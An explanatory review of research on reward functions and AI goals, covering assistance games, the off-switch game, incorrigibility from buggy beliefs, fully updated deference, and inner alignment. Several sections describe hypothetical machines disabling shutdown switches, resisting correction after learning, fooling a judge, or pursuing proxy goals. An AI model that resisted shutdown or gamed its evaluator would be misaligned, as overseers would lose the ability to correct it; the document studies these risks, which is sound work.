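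Each problem has a partial remedy, but Spizzirri argues that the remedies undermine one another. Designers could narrow Hume's gap by collecting richer data on behaviour, but the data would record conflicting values. They could keep the values separate, but data cannot determine which values to include or how much each matters, and the values may change meaning once the system is in use. They could continue collecting data, but people would express their new judgements in the old vocabulary.

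Combining the three arguments adds less than it seems to. If any one of them were decisive, the others would be unnecessary, so the combination matters only if the remedies conflict. The remedies for the first two problems need not conflict. Designers could assume that there are several basic values, that some conflicts between them have no right answer, and that the people affected should decide those cases. They could then use data to learn about each value separately. These assumptions bridge Hume's gap and are consistent with Berlin's pluralism.

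The third problem threatens both remedies, but mainly when the designers freeze the result. Spizzirri largely agrees, since he attributes the trap to what he calls closure, the point at which a specification stops responding to the process it governs. He considers periodic retraining inadequate because the machine still pursues a fixed target between updates. He acknowledges that he has not proved every fixed scheme must fail. He proposes instead a machine whose values and concepts keep developing through interaction with people, and which would still have to act when values conflict. He describes this as a way to live with pluralism rather than solve it.

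### One lie to prevent two

A duty can conflict with maximising reward even when only one value is at stake. Suppose a robot at a hospital reception desk discovers that a faulty update tonight will make it tell two lies, and it can stop the update only by lying to a technician today. A duty not to lie forbids that lie. A reward function that deducts 1 for each lie, with no discounting, gives −1 for lying today and −2 for telling the truth, so a robot that maximises reward will lie.

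A larger penalty would not stop the robot from lying. At 1,000 per lie, one lie totals −1,000 and two total −2,000, so the robot still prefers to lie once. Giving honesty absolute priority over the robot's other aims would not help either, because both options involve lying. Ethical embedding prevents the robot from breaking a norm to do its job better, but here the robot breaks the norm once to avoid breaking it twice.

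Discounting can change the answer. If each day of delay multiplies the penalty by γ, telling the truth costs γ + γ², which is less than 1 when γ is below about 0.62. When γ is below 0.5, the robot would not lie today even to prevent one lie a day for ever:

γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ / (1 − γ) < 1

But the same discount applies to everything else the robot does. A benefit ten days away would count for less than a thousandth of the same benefit today. The robot would refuse to lie because it gave so little weight to the future, which is not why lying is wrong.

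### Building the duty into the outcome

Philosophers have a more general reply: they *consequentialise* the duty by looking for a ranking of outcomes on which doing one's duty always produces the highest-ranked outcome. The philosopher James Dreier, in a passage Brown quotes, describes the method as taking the features of an action that are relevant under a moral theory and building them into the consequences. If a theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise becomes a bad outcome.

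An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* shows why this first move is not enough. Most people think it would be wrong for Abe to break a promise to stop Bert and Carl from breaking theirs. Yet two broken promises are worse than one, other things being equal. The usual solution is to rank outcomes relative to the agent. Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises, so his ranking can put the outcome in which he breaks one below the outcome in which Bert and Carl break two. Douglas Portmore ranks outcomes by how much reason the agent has to prefer them, so that an agent may always bring about the outcome they have most reason to prefer.

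A reward function can easily be relative to an agent in this sense, since a designer can penalise only the machine's own lies. But all three lies in the hospital case are the robot's own, so its ranking would also have to be relative to time, with a lie told on the current day always ranking below any number of later ones. An ordinary reward function gives a number to each state and action, and the machine adds the numbers up, so the ranking does not change from day to day in this way.

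The designer could instead penalise only avoidable lies. The robot cannot help the lies that the update would make it tell, so telling the truth today would incur no penalty, and a maximiser would tell the truth. This repair works because the designer has already decided what the robot is responsible for.

Consequentialising in general also needs the verdicts first, as Shah's construction of a utility function from a policy does. The Footian Procedure, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it, ranks the outcome of every act that a theory permits above the outcome of every alternative that it forbids. Consequentialising can still be useful. The philosopher Seth Lazar consequentialises his theory of duties so that he can use decision theory to work out what the duties require when the facts are uncertain. Someone designing a reward function has much the same motive.

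Brown argues that some theories cannot be consequentialised. He takes consequentialism to mean that right acts are those that maximise a single complete ranking of possible worlds, shared by everyone. This definition excludes theories that give different people different aims. It also excludes theories that allow moral dilemmas in which every available act is wrong, although Dreier regards such theories as implausible.

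Brown's least obvious example is a theory on which an act is right if it produces at least 80 per cent as much well-being as the best act available. Suppose three options produce 80, 100 and 120 units of well-being. The threshold is 96, so the first option is wrong and the second is right. If an option producing 60 replaces the one producing 120, the threshold falls to 80 and the first two options are both right. No single ranking can place the first option both below the second and level with it.

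These limits matter less for a machine than for a moral theory, because the machine only has to act rightly, not reproduce every moral verdict. A machine that always maximised well-being would never do anything wrong by the 80 per cent standard. A reward function written for one machine can reflect that machine's own duties, whatever duties other agents have. In a dilemma where every act is wrong, no design could avoid acting wrongly.

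### Tasks that no reward function expresses

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove that some tasks have no correct Markov reward, meaning one that depends on the current state and action but not on what happened earlier. They judge correctness by what a designer wants rather than by what is right. In their basic case, a reward is correct if every policy the designer finds acceptable is optimal under it and every other policy is worse.

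One of their examples has two states with two possible actions in each, and the designer wants a different action in each state. Swapping the labels of the actions in one state turns this into a requirement of equal treatment. Suppose a robot nurse sees two patients, Ann and Ben, in turn, and can apply rule 1 or rule 2 to each. The robot may use either rule, but it must use the same one for both patients. Let a₁ and a₂ be the total rewards for using rules 1 and 2 on Ann, and b₁ and b₂ the total rewards for using them on Ben.

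| Policy | Total reward | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 for both | a₁ + b₁ | Yes |
| Rule 2 for both | a₂ + b₂ | Yes |
| Rule 1 for Ann, rule 2 for Ben | a₁ + b₂ | No |
| Rule 2 for Ann, rule 1 for Ben | a₂ + b₁ | No |

The totals for the two acceptable policies add up to a₁ + a₂ + b₁ + b₂, and so do the totals for the two unacceptable ones. The acceptable policies therefore cannot both score higher than both unacceptable ones. If the designer makes both acceptable policies optimal, both unacceptable policies become optimal as well.

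The designer could easily fix this by rewarding rule 1 alone, which would rule out an acceptable policy but still make the robot treat the patients alike. Another easy fix is to add to the state a record of which rule the robot used last, since Bowling and colleagues report that extra information in the state resolves this type of counterexample. The difficulty arises because equal treatment is a relation between two actions, and the reward scores each action separately.

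Abel and colleagues also checked how common such tasks are. They tested 200 random tasks per setting in small simulated environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting some tasks had no correct reward, and the proportion rose as the acceptable policies became less alike. When a correct reward exists, their algorithm finds it efficiently. But the algorithm requires a description of the environment, and there may be no single reward that is correct for a task in two environments, even though each environment has one that is.

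Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, apply a stricter test that requires the reward to rank all policies correctly. Training in a complex environment seldom finds the best policy, so the ranking of the others matters too. They prove that several objectives can be combined into one reward only if the desired ranking matches that of a fixed weighted sum of the objectives. This rules out giving one objective absolute priority, judging a policy by its lowest score on any objective, and maximising one objective subject to a minimum on another, as the website moderator did.

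Bowling and colleagues show that a limit of this last kind can also violate the independence axiom. Suppose a machine must keep the risk of serious harm to 10 per cent or less and otherwise be as useful as possible. A plan with a 5 per cent risk and a usefulness of 3 then ranks above a plan with a 15 per cent risk and a usefulness of 8. Suppose instead that each plan is carried out only if a coin lands heads, and that otherwise the machine does nothing, which has zero risk and zero usefulness. The risks fall to 2.5 and 7.5 per cent, both within the limit, and the ranking reverses because the average usefulness is now 1.5 for the first gamble and 4 for the second. This could be a reason to give up the axiom, or to doubt that a limit on average risk captures what people mean by a duty.

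Skalse and Abate also consider instructions about what a machine could do, such as always being able to return to where it started. An ordinary reward can capture such an instruction in any one environment, but apart from trivial cases, no single reward captures it in every environment. The penalty for avoidable lies has a similar weakness, because whether a lie was avoidable depends on what else the robot could have done.

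Other results give the hopeful view more support. Skalse and Abate show that if the designer only wants one particular policy to be optimal, some reward will make it so, provided the policy always takes the same action in the same state. This helps to explain how ethical embedding can produce the right optimal conduct with a finite weight, even though no weighted sum reproduces absolute priority across all policies. Skalse and Abate add that specialised reinforcement learning algorithms can handle many of the tasks that a single reward cannot express. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) contains a proof that a list of rewards can pick out any set of policies that do not choose at random, which would include the two fair ones. The theorems therefore limit what a single reward can express, but leave open whether machines could learn moral conduct by other means.

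### Judging acts and choosing them

An agent might choose worse by calculating with a reward function, even one that ranked everything correctly. Philosophers distinguish a *criterion of rightness*, which says what makes an act right, from a *decision procedure*, a method for choosing what to do. In 1984 Peter Railton used this distinction to defend consequentialism. Someone who believes that good consequences make acts right can still do more good by not always weighing consequences, for instance when spending time with a friend. Brown gives the example of falling asleep, which is often harder when people try to do it.

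Suppose that, contrary to the duty not to lie, a lie is right whenever it prevents two others, and that the hospital robot is correct 40 per cent of the time when it predicts that a lie will do this. Each such lie adds one and prevents 0.8 on average, so there would be fewer lies overall if the robot never lied. A robot that calculated perfectly would allow for its own unreliability and also refuse to lie. But it would need to know how often its predictions were correct, because at 60 per cent each lie would prevent 1.2 others on average and lying would reduce the total.

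Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, doubts that the two roles can be separated in reinforcement learning systems. She argues that these systems reason like act utilitarians, who make a new calculation for each act. A utilitarian who follows a rule because it usually does the most good has a reason to break it whenever breaking it would do more good, and so must still calculate for each act.

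Roff's argument fits a machine that searches for the highest-scoring action each time it acts. It fits a typical chatbot trained with RLHF less well, because the chatbot usually runs without the reward model once deployed. Training can use the reward to shape the chatbot's policy, and that policy may include something as simple as a habit of not lying.

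## The case for keeping the machine uncertain about its objective

Stuart Russell is willing to suppose that a reward function could describe what people want, but he objects to giving a machine any version of that function as final. In most AI research, people give a machine a fixed objective to pursue. Russell (2022) calls this approach the standard model in *If We Succeed*. It suits a game like Go, where everyone knows exactly what counts as winning. Elsewhere, people rarely manage to state everything they care about, and a more capable machine can do more damage by ignoring whatever they left out.

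The machine Russell proposes starts out unsure what people want and learns from their behaviour, including requests, commands, permissions and even inaction. A learned reward function is "correct" here if it matches the preferences of the person the machine serves. It can be correct even if those preferences are bad, and Russell counts the preferences of evil individuals among the unsolved problems.

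Uncertainty about the objective changes a robot's behaviour only if the robot can learn more. Suppose a household robot is deciding whether to throw out a box of old papers. It assigns a probability of 0.6 to the owner wanting them gone, in which case throwing them out is worth +10 to her, and 0.4 to her keeping them for a reason, in which case it is worth −10. The average value is 2. If the robot cannot find out more, it will throw the papers out, just as it would if it were certain that doing so was worth 2. Russell accepts this, but points out that the averaging is valid only when no further evidence can arrive. If the robot can ask the owner first, its uncertainty gives it a reason to do so.

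### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a mathematical model, which researchers now call an *assistance game*. Russell is one of the authors. The game has two players, a human and a robot, and works as follows:

1. Chance picks a starting state and a parameter θ, which describes what the human wants. The human sees θ. The robot knows only how likely each value is.
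2. At each step, both players see the current state s and choose actions, a_H for the human and a_R for the robot.
3. Both receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), and see what the other did.
4. The world moves to a new state, and the players repeat steps 2 and 3.

The robot tries to maximise the expected total of a reward it cannot see. This differs from inferring the human's reward function and adopting it. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn to bring her coffee, not to want coffee for itself.

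The shared reward also gives the human a reason to teach the robot. In one of the paper's examples, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.52, so she slightly prefers paperclips, and the robot starts out treating all values between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If she makes two paperclips, the robot learns only that θ is above a half, and it makes 90 paperclips, which are worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each, the robot can infer that she hardly minds which she gets, and it makes 50 of each, which are worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses her 0.04 in the first round but gains her 3.2 in the second.

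An efficient demonstration is therefore not always informative. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes that what the robot learns from an action in these games also depends on the human's entire policy. Choosing one paperclip and one staple is a sign of near-indifference only if someone with a strong preference would have chosen differently.

### The off-switch game

A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to stop people switching it off, because it cannot achieve the objective once it is off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) ask in *The Off-Switch Game* whether uncertainty about the objective removes this reason. In their game, the robot can act at once, bypassing the human; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or defer, by proposing the action and letting the human either allow it or press the off switch.

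Let U be what the action is worth to the human, and let π(U) be the probability that she allows it. The robot's incentive to defer, Δ, is the value of deferring minus the value of the better alternative:

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

In the example of the old papers, acting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off has a value of 0. An owner who never errs will allow the action only when it is worth +10, so deferring has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. This is 4 more than acting, so Δ is 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with such an owner Δ is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the robot is uncertain whether the action is good or bad. This is because the owner blocks only harmful actions.

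The result depends on the link between the switch and what the person wants. If lightning had a 50% chance of turning the robot off while it waited, waiting would be worth 1, while acting at once would be worth 2.

### How deference fades

People make mistakes, and a confident robot may do better without them. Suppose the owner gives the wrong answer with probability e, whichever answer is right, and the robot's probability that the action is good is p. The values are then:

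acting = 10 × (2p − 1)

deferring = 10 × (p − e)

When p is above one half, deferring is better only if the owner's error rate, e, is lower than the robot's own chance of being wrong, 1 − p.

| Probability that the action is good | Act | Defer to a person who never errs | Defer to a person who errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| 0.90 | 8.0 | 9.0 | 8.5 |
| 0.95 | 9.0 | 9.5 | 9.0 |
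| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |

At 0.99 confidence, the robot throws out the papers without asking. This is the right decision if its confidence is justified, and ignoring a person is sometimes sensible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue, for example, that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

They also analyse a more realistic kind of error, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², then

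Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)

Here π′(U) measures how strongly the person's decision responds to the action's value, and P(correction) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to defer when it is uncertain and the person is responsive, and less reason when it has a strong opinion about the action.

A designer could keep the robot deferential by making it less certain than the evidence warrants, but this would make it less useful. In the paper's simulations, the robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and forcing it to defer loses more value when it has more actions to choose from.

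Later papers extend the analysis. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a robot with no uncertainty will disable its switch when the person is imperfectly rational. So uncertainty is necessary to prevent this in that setting, but the table shows that it is not sufficient.

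### Treating a stated reward as evidence

A machine can learn from the reward function a designer writes without taking it literally. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the stated reward as evidence about the one the designer intended, which is what "correct" means here.

Their example is a robot that has to reach a target. Its designer, Alice, expects grass and dirt, so she rewards it for arriving quickly and staying off the grass. She never thinks about lava. If the robot meets lava and takes her reward literally, it may drive straight in. But the robot also knows which environment she designed the reward for. It can assume that she was likely to choose a reward that produced good behaviour there:

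P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true reward earned in training)

The exponent uses the average true reward that a robot would earn in the training environment by following the stated reward, and β is the robot's estimate of how good Alice is at designing rewards. Since that environment contained no lava, a reward that severely penalised lava would have led to the same behaviour as the one she wrote. The robot therefore cannot infer from her stated reward whether she wants it to avoid lava. A kitchen robot tested only in homes without pets could be similarly uncertain about how its designer wants it to treat a family cat.

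The robot's behaviour also depends on how it plans under this uncertainty. Suppose a short route crosses one square of lava and has a reward of −3 before counting the lava, while a detour has a reward of −7. The robot assigns equal probability to the lava's reward being −10, 0 or +10. The lava's expected reward is 0, so a robot that maximises expected reward drives through it. The robot in the experiment plans for the worst case instead, in which the short route scores −13 and the detour −7, so it takes the detour.

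Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on simulated maps in which 5 per cent of the squares were lava. Their robot entered the lava less often than one that took the reward literally, even when it had no lava sensor and had to work from 50 raw measurements. Both robots did worse when the designer had defined the reward on the output of a classifier. The classifier could mistake lava for the target, which misled the literal robot. The other robot did worse because the classifier had already sorted the terrain, which made it harder to infer which rewards the designer might have meant.

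Worst-case planning also makes the robot avoid pleasant surprises, such as a pot of gold. The paper predicts that asking the designer follow-up questions will be important. It also notes that the possibilities the robot considers must include a reasonable approximation of the true reward. Much of the criticism of Russell's position stems from this requirement.

### Errors in the machine's own beliefs

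The off-switch theorem assumes that the machine's beliefs are sound. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when a programming error corrupts them. In its example game, the machine can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. A person knows the risky action's value and advises the machine.

In 10 per cent of cases the machine has a sign error and calculates the value of the risky action as 2 + 52θ. This gives 2 or 54, both better than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the person says. Half of these cases end in a loss of 50, which contributes −2.5 to the average result. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the average is negative however well the person plays. An off switch does not help, because the faulty machine is uncertain about θ but calculates that carrying on is better for either value.

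Carey then tries some repairs:

- The designers can hard-code the machine to obey the switch. The person recommends the safe action and shuts down any machine that does otherwise, which yields 0.9 on average. But a faulty machine that can avoid the states where the switch works will do so.
- They can offer a large reward for shutting down. A machine without the fault will then shut down too, and nobody gains anything.
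- They can pay the machine exactly what it expects to lose by shutting down. A trivial benefit from avoiding the switch is then enough to make it do so.

He recommends a small shutdown module whose code engineers can verify separately, and thinks it feasible to describe such a system within the assistance-game framework. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a more general negative result for machines that only maximise expected reward under their beliefs. It assumes, among other things, that the machine's reward function scores some states people consider catastrophic above zero and scores shutting down at exactly zero.

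A defender can rightly answer that no design is safe from every bug. But an off switch is supposed to work when other precautions have failed, and one that works only when the machine's beliefs are sound is least reliable in those cases.

### Fully updated deference

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky raised the problem of *fully updated deference*, which can arise even without a bug. A robot defers because the human's decision is evidence about her preferences. Once it has learned everything it can from watching her, a command to stop gives it no new information, and it has no further reason to obey. If it foresees this, it may resist shutdown now so that it can finish learning and act on the result.

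The robot with the papers could disable its switch, study the owner's habits and then decide for itself. If it learned her wishes perfectly, this plan would be worth 6, as much as deferring to an owner who never errs and more than the 5.5 from deferring to one who errs 5 per cent of the time. "The Off-Switch Game" acknowledges this possibility, but in its model the human's decision about the switch is the only source of information.

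Whether this does any harm depends on what the robot ends up believing. If it has learned what the owner wants, it will keep the papers she needs, and ignoring her mistaken command helps her. The robot becomes dangerous when it is confident of something false, for instance because its designers left the truth out of the possibilities it considers. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a plain-language account of the dispute, describes a hypothetical AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. The AI is unsure which colour that is, but learning more about colours will never make it reconsider the paperclips.

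Defenders can therefore say that the real problem is bad starting beliefs, and that a machine with good ones would be right to become less deferential as it learned. Critics can accept this and still object, because they wanted a way to correct machines whose designers got those beliefs wrong. Their objection succeeds against the claim that uncertainty guarantees a working off switch, but it is weaker against using uncertainty as a temporary safeguard while the machine still has a lot to learn.

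### Misleading answers and unwelcome information

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that a machine might not defer even when uncertain. His first reason is that it might not value learning. The off-switch theorem resembles a proof by the statistician I. J. Good that free information never makes a decision-maker worse off in expectation. The proof assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain to revise its beliefs by the rules of probability. Exact revision is computationally intractable in general, and an advanced machine might realise that its reasoning could go wrong. Designers might also prefer a machine that gives extra weight to bad outcomes, and such a machine will sometimes avoid information because the information could mislead it.

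This last point creates a tension between two methods that Russell helped to develop. Inverse reward design relies on worst-case planning, but the off-switch theorem assumes a robot that maximises expected reward. Suppose the robot with the papers plans for the worst case and its owner errs 5 per cent of the time. If the action is bad, deferring is worth 0.05 × −10 = −0.5 and switching off is worth 0, so the robot would turn itself off instead of asking.

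Neth's second reason is that people send misleading signals, because they lie, deceive themselves or are misheard. He imagines an assistant that may book a hotel for Alice. By its estimate, the booking is equally likely to be worth any amount to her from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, while asking her and following her answer is worth 40.5 if the answer is always accurate. If the answer is misleading more than about 1.2 per cent of the time, the assistant does better by booking without asking. Her answer might still be useful information, but at an error rate of 2 per cent the assistant would book the hotel even if she said no.

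Neth accepts the obvious reply that a machine should not defer to someone who is probably mistaken, provided the machine's starting beliefs are reasonable. But the off-switch game was meant to avoid having to specify the right reward function, and he thinks the right starting beliefs are presumably just as hard to specify. Against the objection that failures to defer would be rare, he argues that misleading signals are common and that a single irreversible failure could be catastrophic. He is still open to teaching machines what people want as they go along, but disputes the claim that they are guaranteed to defer.

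The defenders could settle for a conditional guarantee. *Human Control* (2023) contains a proof that an assistance-game agent will accept shutdown if four conditions hold, including that the person never requests an unnecessary shutdown and that the agent knows what the person has observed. Engineers can check for these conditions, though a toddler or a hurried user would fail the first.

### Building assistance games at scale

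For years, researchers could solve only very small assistance games. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) cut the computation by an exponential factor and dropped the assumption that the human is rational, but games still typically had around ten possible goals or fewer.

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built an assistance game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. An assistant helps a person build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft without seeing the plan. Both players gain a point for each correct block placed or removed and lose a point for each incorrect one. Proximal policy optimisation, the algorithm common in RLHF, learned to do almost nothing, because an assistant that does not know the plan usually gets blocks wrong at first. The researchers'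 own algorithm separates prediction from choosing actions. A neural network predicts the plan and the person's next moves, and a search procedure uses those predictions to choose an action.

Training the assistant required a simulated person. To make one, the researchers recorded five people building houses and combined imitation of their moves with planning. The simulated person matched both how people played and how fast they built. The researchers then compared their assistant with one that learned by imitating a human expert.

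| Assistant | Actions by the simulated person | Share of the house built by the assistant | Helpfulness rating from real players, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – | – |
| Trained by imitation | 241 | 2.9% | 1.7 |
| Trained on the assistance game | 179 | 26.0% | 3.1 |
| Human expert | – | – | 4.0 |

The assistant also learned from corrections. If it built a wall too high and the player broke one block, it removed the others. Russell's theory predicts this responsiveness, here shown in a far larger game than before. However, the true plan was always among the possibilities the assistant could represent, and the experiment had no off switch, so it did not test the objections of Carey and Neth. The researchers also did not compare their method with full RLHF, which they considered hard to apply to single moves in a two-player game.

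Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots in a similar way. One language model would play a user with a task, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would have a reason to ask clarifying questions, and fooling the user would not raise its score. But the judge's score would be a proxy for completing the task, so the assistant might learn to fool the judge.

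*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies repeated games between a human and an assistant in which the assistant sees only the human's actions. It measures regret for the pair together, because a good assistant is of little use if it misreads what the human does.

### What the position concedes

Like the original claim, Russell's proposal assumes that there is a true reward to learn. In the standard assistance game, the human knows this reward from the start, and it never changes. Russell recognises that real people act irrationally and that their preferences change, and he treats both as problems for further research. Someone who agrees with Berlin that values have no common measure would reject the assumption that a true reward exists, however uncertain the robot is about it.

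He also describes the standard model as an extreme case of his own model, suitable when people can specify the relevant objectives completely and correctly. A machine in an assistance game that became certain of the true reward would maximise it. If designers had starting beliefs good enough to lead a machine to that reward, they could do the learning first, inspect the result and install it as a fixed objective, as the original claim recommends.

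Russell and the claim's supporters therefore disagree mainly about whether anyone will ever be justified in treating the learning as finished. Even a correct reward function would not remove every reason for a machine to defer to people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out in the off-switch paper that a robot could know exactly what a person wants but lack a crucial fact about the world, so it might choose an action that the person knows would be disastrous.

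## The case that trained systems do not adopt their reward as a goal

Russell and those who hold the hopeful view both assume that a machine pursues the objective its designers give it. This is true of an imaginary robot defined as a maximiser, but real systems get their behaviour from training, and training a system on a reward may not make it pursue that reward. Critics argue that even a correct reward function, one that gives the right score to everything the system could do both in training and afterwards, would not determine the system's goals.

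### What a reward does during training

Proximal policy optimisation and many other reinforcement learning algorithms are policy-gradient methods. The policy is a neural network whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters θ. After the system takes action a in state s, the basic algorithm adjusts them:

change in θ = α × G × ∇ log π(a | s)

Each update moves the network's parameters in the direction that makes an action more likely in the state where it was taken. The size of the change is proportional to the step size α and to G, the return that followed the action. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) describes the result as training that reinforces an action in proportion to its return. A return of 2 changes the parameters twice as much as a return of 1, and a return of 0 leaves them unchanged. Reward only scales the changes to the parameters that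 produced the action, and the network gets no copy of the reward function.

Suppose a robot has to fetch one of two medicine bottles, and in training the requested bottle always has a red cap. The robot's network contains two rules. One, with strength a, favours the bottle whose label matches the request. The other, with strength b, favours a red cap. Colour is easier to detect than writing, so the cap registers three times as strongly as the label. The robot picks the requested bottle with probability

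p = 1 / [1 + exp(−(a + 3b))]

The reward function correctly gives 1 for the requested bottle and 0 for the other. Each success raises a by α(1 − p) and b by 3α(1 − p). If both start at 0 and α is 0.1, the first success adds 0.05 to a and 0.15 to b, and b stays three times as large as a. Once the robot is right 99 per cent of the time, a is about 0.46 and b about 1.38.

Then the pharmacy puts the red cap on the other bottle. The two rules now point to different bottles, so a + 3b becomes a − 3b, and the robot fetches the right bottle only about 2.5 per cent of the time. The reward function would score these failures correctly, but training is over, so the scores no longer change the robot's behaviour. Both rules would have earned full reward in every training case, and the red-cap rule became the stronger one only because colour was easier to detect.

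The designers could fix this by training the robot on some bottles with misleading caps, because each success on those would raise a and lower b. But they would have to notice the coincidence first, and a complicated task may contain many such coincidences.

### Turner's argument

Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* defines a reward optimiser as a system that reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. In his example, a trainer rewards a trash-collecting robot by pressing a button. If the robot later learns what the button does, it could press the button itself. But this would train it to press buttons instead of collecting trash, so a robot that cares about collecting trash has a reason not to press it.

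Turner rejects the usual counterargument that training must produce systems that want reward because it selects them for high reward. By the same reasoning, people would generally try to maximise their genetic fitness, because evolution selected them for it, and they do not. Selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies it, such as reaching the goal or, if the goal is the only red object, reaching something red.

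He also doubts that the guarantees for methods such as Q-learning help, because a robot that tried every action in the real world would soon destroy itself.

In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to policy-gradient methods that do not plan with a model of the world. The original essay also left open what happens when training starts from a language model. This is a serious gap, because the trash robot begins with no concept of reward, whereas a language model has already been trained on text about machine learning. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, expect models to use such knowledge when choosing actions, because doing so would earn them more reward on many tasks. If a model sometimes reasons about its reward and this helps it score well, training can strengthen that reasoning too.

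### Inner and outer alignment

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the standard terms for this problem. *Outer alignment* means that the training objective matches what the designers intend. *Inner alignment* means that the objective the trained system pursues, if it pursues one, matches the training objective. A correct reward function achieves outer alignment but does not by itself achieve inner alignment.

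The system may not pursue any objective. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser only if it searches internally for options that score highly on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything, and a neural network may likewise be a collection of habits. If the system is an optimiser, two choices take place:

θ* = the θ that maximises E[O_base(π_θ)]

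π_θ = the π that maximises E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

O_base is the training objective, and O_mesa is the system's own objective. The first line shows how training chooses the parameters. O_mesa does not appear there because the choice depends only on the behaviour the parameters produce.

Suppose pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns the lamp on, and the reward is for light. A system that values light and one that values pressing buttons will both press the button as often as they can. The timing of the reward in the data shows that it is for light, but training still cannot separate the two systems because they behave identically.

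Hubinger and colleagues suggest that training may even favour proxies because they take less computation. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly reduces its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Children instead avoid stubbing their toes because it hurts, which requires no such calculation.

A system with the wrong goal may also behave well because it has a false belief. For example, a hypothetical cleaning robot might want as little stuff as possible to exist and believe that the dirt it removes is destroyed. It would clean well until it learned that the dirt still exists, so more accurate beliefs would make its behaviour worse.

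### The objective satisfaction assumption

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, criticise a broader belief, which they call the *objective satisfaction assumption*: that training produces a model which actually satisfies its objective. Let L(f) measure how badly a model f does across everything it will meet in use. The assumption is that the trained model, f̂, has the lowest L of any possible function. Maier and colleagues divide its shortfall from the best function, f*, into three parts:

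L(f̂) − L(f*) = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error

- Approximation error arises because the network cannot represent the best function exactly.
- Estimation error arises because the training data are a limited and often biased sample of what the model will meet.
- Optimisation error arises because training stops before it finds the best parameters for those data.

For example, suppose the best possible medicine robot never fails. The best one that the network can represent fails 0.1 per cent of the time, the best one according to the training data fails 2 per cent of the time, and the one that training produces fails 2.5 per cent of the time. The three errors are 0.1, 1.9 and 0.5 percentage points, and the second is the estimation error. Maier and colleagues consider estimation error the most consequential because it changes the target of training. Far more functions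 fit a limited set of data than are optimal in the world, as the red cap illustrates.

The assumption is so strict that a model that made one mistake in a billion would violate it, so refuting it proves little on its own. It also concerns how well a system performs rather than what it is trying to do. A beginner at chess usually loses despite trying to win, and a bottle cap can work perfectly without having a goal. The errors threaten the original claim only if they are large or, like the preference for red caps, consistently push the system towards something else.

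### Machines that plan with a learned reward

Some machines do use a reward function to choose their actions. Ngo and colleagues describe one called PlaNet, which has learned to predict the result of each action and the reward in each state. At every step it generates many sequences of actions, predicts the states each would lead to and adds up the predicted rewards. It then refines its plan in favour of the sequences with the highest totals.

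If the medicine robot worked like this and used the correct reward function, it would fetch the requested bottle whatever the colour of the cap. The step from reward to policy would then hold, apart from errors in prediction and search. People disagree about how many systems work this way. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted in response to Turner's essay, the writer Gwern argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

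But PlaNet's reward model is also trained, so it may be wrong about situations that training did not cover. Hubinger and colleagues make this point about all such designs. A planner whose reward model gave points for red caps would be very good at fetching them. Ngo and colleagues add that better predictions could make a planner's conduct worse, because it would plan more competently towards the wrong goal. The designers could avoid this by building the correct reward function into the planner, provided the function can score predictions as well as real events.

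*What Values May an AI Learn?* considers a chatbot with a critic, a separate component that sets the chatbot's goals by learning to predict human ratings. The critic might learn to favour statements that match the chatbot's beliefs, which would reward honesty, or statements that match the user's beliefs. The second rule predicts ratings better, because people give good ratings to falsehoods they believe and sometimes give bad ratings to truths they reject.

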